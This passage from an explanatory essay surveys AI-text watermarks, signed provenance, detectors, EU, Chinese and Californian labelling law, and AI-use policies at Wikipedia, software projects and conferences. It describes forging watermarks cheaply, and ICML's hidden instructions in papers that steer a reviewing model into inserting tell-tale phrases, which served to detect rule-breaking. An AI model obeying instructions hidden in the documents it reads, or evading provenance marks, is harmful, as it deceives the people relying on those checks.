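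Kirchenbauer and colleagues later found that they could still detect a watermark after people had paraphrased the text, but they needed about 800 tokens on average. Watermarks also work poorly where the model has little choice of words, as in code, quotations and commands. The most important part of a setup guide, the command, is therefore the part least able to carry a watermark.

Google's version, SynthID-Text, chooses among likely words by a different method. Dathathri and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that users rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally in a test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, so quality is not a strong objection. A bigger problem is that each detector recognises only the watermarks it has keys for. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the companies working with Google on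 transparency tools. That work could make shared detection easier.

A missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text, since anyone who runs an open model can switch the watermark off. Finding a watermark doesn't prove that a model wrote the text either, because people can forge one. Jovanović and colleagues did so in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) after spending less than $50 on queries to the watermarked model.

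### What a signature proves

The best-known standard for signed provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The signing software calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. It adds a manifest, a list of statements such as which program made the file, when, and what edits followed. It then signs the hash and the statements with a private key. Anyone can check the signature against the signer's public certificate.

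A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed those statements about that exact file, and that nobody has changed either since. It doesn't prove that the statements are true, so a software company could sign a setup guide with the wrong command in it and the signature would still be valid.

Signed manifests suit photographs and PDFs better than ordinary prose. People usually share a photograph as a whole file, although many websites remove its manifest. They copy prose a paragraph at a time, and a copied paragraph no longer matches the hash of the whole page. Recent versions of the C2PA specification include a way to store a manifest in plain text as invisible characters, but retyping the text removes them, and so do websites that clean up pasted text.

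Most software projects already record changes with Git, which is better suited to their documentation. Git gives every commit a hash that depends on its content and on everything before it, and developers can sign their commits. A project can therefore show exactly which version of a guide a maintainer approved. But if an agent works through a developer's account, its commits may have the developer's signature even when the developer hasn't read them.

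### Detectors and false accusations

When nobody has marked a text, the only way to enforce a rule against AI writing is to judge the wording. Detector errors that roughly cancel out in a survey of the web are more serious here, because each false positive accuses a student or author who can rarely prove they wrote the text themselves. In 2023, Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 English-exam essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61%. The best current detectors do much better, but even a 1% false-positive rate would mean 200 false accusations among 20,000 human submissions.

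The organisers of ICML, a large machine learning conference, used a more reliable test on its 2026 reviewers, some of whom had agreed not to use language models. They hid instructions in the papers for a model to include particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a very long list, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use them by accident. The organisers rejected nearly 500 papers whose authors had broken their agreement as reviewers. The test caught only people who gave the whole file to a model and didn't notice the odd phrases, so it is weak evidence of how many others broke the rule.

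### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 requires companies that provide AI systems to mark generated text in a form that software can detect. Organisations that use these systems to publish text informing people about matters of public interest must label it visibly, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers until 2 December to mark the output of systems already on the market. According to the law firm Cobalt (2026), nobody has to mark content that was in circulation before August, so the rules don't cover AI text that was already online. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

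The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) interpret the article and exclude much of what agents produce. Providers don't have to mark source code, its comments, configuration files or messages that only machines read. A manual written for people would normally need a mark. A context file such as AGENTS.md is harder to classify, because it is mainly for agents but people can read it too.

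The European Commission also lists AI translations among the minor changes that need no mark. This exempts useful work, but the Pravda network could also use it to translate millions of articles with a system that leaves no watermark. Providers don't have to keep a full history of where content came from or who changed it, so the compulsory mark shows only that AI was involved.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how providers can comply. It requires both signed metadata and a watermark for images, audio, video and document files. For ordinary text, it requires only a watermark, on the assumption that such text can't carry metadata. Signatories must watermark text longer than 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, although the code acknowledges that this will be less reliable than for very long text. To compensate, they may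 restrict the detector to verified experts. Ordinary readers may then be unable to check a page, even though the rule is meant to help people recognise AI text.

Signing the code is voluntary and doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies with the law. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, which publishes Grokipedia, isn't on the Commission's list, but it still has to follow the law.

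### The exception for reviewed text

The duty to publicly label AI-generated text covers subjects such as politics, public health, the environment and consumer safety. It doesn't cover novels, private messages or ordinary product descriptions. A shop could publish a generated description with an invented battery life and no AI label, although consumer law might still forbid the false claim.

The European Commission requires the review that exempts a text from labelling to be done by someone who knows the subject, examines the substance of the text and at least checks its facts. A spelling check, a quick approval or a check by another AI system doesn't count, so Grok's checks of its own encyclopedia articles wouldn't qualify. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the review, the exemption no longer applies. The publisher should also disclose who holds editorial responsibility and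 how to contact them.

A visible label under this rule therefore suggests that nobody reviewed the text properly, though a cautious publisher may also label reviewed text. A missing label is much harder to interpret. A person may have written the page, an editor may have reviewed AI-written text, the rule may not apply, or the publisher may be breaking it. The publisher judges whether its own review was good enough, and readers don't get a record of that review.

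IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* reports that organisations signing the part of the code about labels commit to having policies for human review and editorial responsibility. News organisations can rely on their existing procedures, which avoids duplicate paperwork. However, having a policy doesn't show that it was followed for a particular article.

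### China and California

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have applied since 1 September 2025. Services that generate text must put a visible notice at its beginning, middle or end, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must look for these marks when users post material. They label a post as AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-generated if only the user says so, and as "suspected" if the platform merely detects signs of AI.

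These three levels show readers how strong the evidence is, which a single label would not. But the last level depends on detectors, so a human author's text can be labelled "suspected". A user can ask for text without a visible notice if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must then keep a record for at least six months. Unlike the EU, China has no exception for text that an editor has reviewed, so its labels don't show whether anyone checked the facts.

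California's AI Transparency Act takes effect on 2 August 2026, under an amendment passed in 2025. It requires AI providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in generated images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool for detecting them. The law doesn't cover text, so it doesn't require a mark on AI-written articles.

### Do people comply, and do labels help?

It is too early to judge compliance with Article 50, but people often ignored earlier disclosure rules. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found that only 38% added adequate machine-readable marks. Most had no legal duty to do so at the time, so the figure is a baseline rather than a measure of noncompliance.

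In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell and colleagues read 100 articles that a detector had flagged as AI text and found a disclosure in only five. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu searched about 75,000 scientific papers published since 2023 and found only 76 that declared AI use. Many of the other authors may not have used AI, so the share that broke a rule is unknown. AI use grew about as fast in journals with an AI policy as in journals without one, which suggests the policies had little effect.

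A label may also mislead readers about accuracy. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people less likely to believe or share it, whether it was true or false. A label saying "false" had about three times the effect. Readers who distrust every labelled page will reject some good information, and they may trust unlabelled pages too much.

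Rahman and colleagues describe another experiment on labels, in which 37 students reviewing code accepted slightly fewer changes when the researchers attributed them to a machine. The supposed author was an older repair program, not a modern agent.

### Wikipedia, software projects and scholarly venues

Institutions that receive submissions can set stricter rules for them than a government can set for the whole web. In March 2026, editors of the English Wikipedia agreed to ban using language models to write or rewrite articles. Editors may still use a model to suggest small corrections to their own writing, or to produce a first translation if they know both languages well enough to check it.

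Under an earlier Wikipedia rule, in force since August 2025, administrators can delete a page without the usual week of discussion if it shows that nobody read the model's output. Signs include a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user or references to works that don't exist. These are better grounds for deletion than a suspicious writing style, and Wikipedia's guidance warns editors not to punish people for style alone. But Wiki Education found that invented sources are much rarer than real sources that don't support the sentence citing them, so the rule misses the more common fault.

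Software projects differ over whether to accept AI-written code. Gentoo, a version of Linux, forbids it, partly because of doubts about copyright. Maintainers can't reliably tell whether a contributor has obeyed such a ban. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, accept AI-assisted changes and ask contributors to name the tool in an "Assisted-by" line. Only a person may add the separate line that certifies the right to submit the code. LLVM, a project that builds programming tools, requires contributors to read everything a model wrote for them and be able to answer questions about it.

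Rahman and colleagues report that most project policies now follow this second approach, allowing AI but requiring disclosure, human involvement and accountability. They cite a study that linked such policies to more disclosure of AI use and longer exchanges during review. The policies may have caused both, or projects may have adopted them because AI contributions were already increasing. Longer exchanges may mean more careful review or just more work for maintainers.

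Researchers post papers on arXiv, an online archive, usually before peer review. The archive's volunteer moderators check that a paper is suitable but don't review it fully. In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting literature reviews and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. It blamed a flood of such papers, which language models had made easy to write. The change leaves the reviewing to journals and conferences, and it delays good papers along with bad ones. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, said that authors would face a one-year ban if their paper contained clear evidence, such as invented references, that they hadn't checked a model's output. Like Wikipedia's deletion rule, this penalises people for failing to check AI output rather than for using AI.

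ICLR, another machine learning conference, allowed authors and reviewers to use language models for its 2026 meeting if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. Pangram, which sells the detector it used, estimated that models wrote 21% of the roughly 76,000 reviews entirely. The figure doesn't show how many of those reviewers checked the model's points.

Bans on AI use can work briefly. After the American Association for Cancer Research prohibited its journals' reviewers from using AI in late 2023, the share of reviews that Pangram flagged fell by half, but by early 2024 it had more than doubled. Reviewers may have stopped worrying once they saw no enforcement, or the tools may have become more attractive as they improved.

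### Measures aimed at the check itself

Other measures make checking easier, record who checked, or reduce how much needs checking. All of them require time or money, often from someone other than the person who used AI to save time.

| Measure | Main cost | Who bears it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to exact sources and versions | Finding sources and following up changes | Writers and maintainers | The source doesn't support the claim |
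| Named reviewers | Careful reading and personal responsibility | Reviewers | People approve text they haven't read |
| Expiry dates | Repeated checks of pages that are still correct | Maintainers | Someone renews the date without checking |
| Limits on submissions | Delays and lost contributions | Contributors, including careful ones | People open several accounts |
| Archives of older human text | Storage and legal permissions | Libraries, archives and AI developers | The text becomes outdated |
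| Payment for review | Fees | Publishers or authors | Reviewers hurry or pass the work to a model |

In the backup program example, the sentence saying that a value of 30 keeps backups for 30 days could have linked to the exact lines of code it describes, in the version the writer used. A program could then have flagged the sentence for review when the agent changed those lines to count backups instead of days. A link to the latest code would have opened the new lines without showing that they had changed.

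The workload depends on how often the code changes. If a manual has 500 linked claims and 3% of the linked passages change each month, somebody has to recheck 15 claims a month, which takes two and a half hours at ten minutes each. The program can't detect a sentence that was wrong from the start, or a change elsewhere in the code that alters how the linked lines behave.

A useful record of review names the reviewer, the exact version they read and what they did, such as running every command on a new computer. Linux kernel developers define their "Reviewed-by" line in writing. A reviewer who adds it states that they have done a technical review, told the author their concerns, and believe the change is worthwhile and free of known serious problems. The line doesn't guarantee that the code works, but readers can know what the reviewer has claimed.

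Linking that record to a hash of the text would mean that any later change cancels the approval. Publishers could use this to apply the EU's rule about AI edits after review. Even correcting a comma would cancel the approval, so somebody would have to decide which changes need another full reading. Naming reviewers publicly may make them more careful, but it can also discourage volunteers who fear blame for an honest mistake.

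Expiry dates could reduce the number of outdated file paths in context files. Ghimire and Damian found that about one path in a hundred went out of date each month. At that rate, if nobody repaired them, 3% would be wrong after 90 days and 11% after a year. With a 90-day limit, though, about 97 of every 100 checks would find nothing wrong. Rechecking a page when the code behind it changes is more efficient if the code is available. For a closed-source product or an online service, a date may be the only practical trigger.

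Deleting a page when it expires could remove the only guide available. Keeping it with a notice that, for example, nobody has checked it since March lets readers decide how far to trust it. The notice helps AI systems only if their developers give the model the date along with the text.

Limits on submissions, like curl's maximum of two open pull requests, directly reduce reviewers' workload. If someone with ten possible changes submits only the best two, maintainers also see better work on average. A fee is more flexible than a fixed limit. For its 2026 meeting, the AI conference IJCAI charged $100 for any paper with an author who had another submission, and planned to spend the money on peer review. But a $100 fee can keep out a student in a poor country while barely affecting a company.

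Collections of human text from before late 2022 can help developers limit model collapse and help researchers test detectors. But old text also contains errors, and it can't describe software released since. In 2024, Robyn Speer stopped updating wordfreq, a database of how often people use words in different languages, partly because generated text had made the web an unreliable record of human language. The older figures remain useful, but they no longer show how people write.

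The evidence on paying reviewers is modest. The journal *Critical Care Medicine* offered some reviewers $250 for a report. About 53% accepted the invitation, compared with 48% of those who received no offer, and the paid reports arrived about a day sooner, with no clear difference in quality. A fee per report also rewards speed, so a publisher would need to check a sample of the reports. But payment moves the cost of checking closer to the person who creates the work. A company that had to pay $20 to have each generated page checked would spend $1,000 on fifty pages, and might decide it needed only ten.
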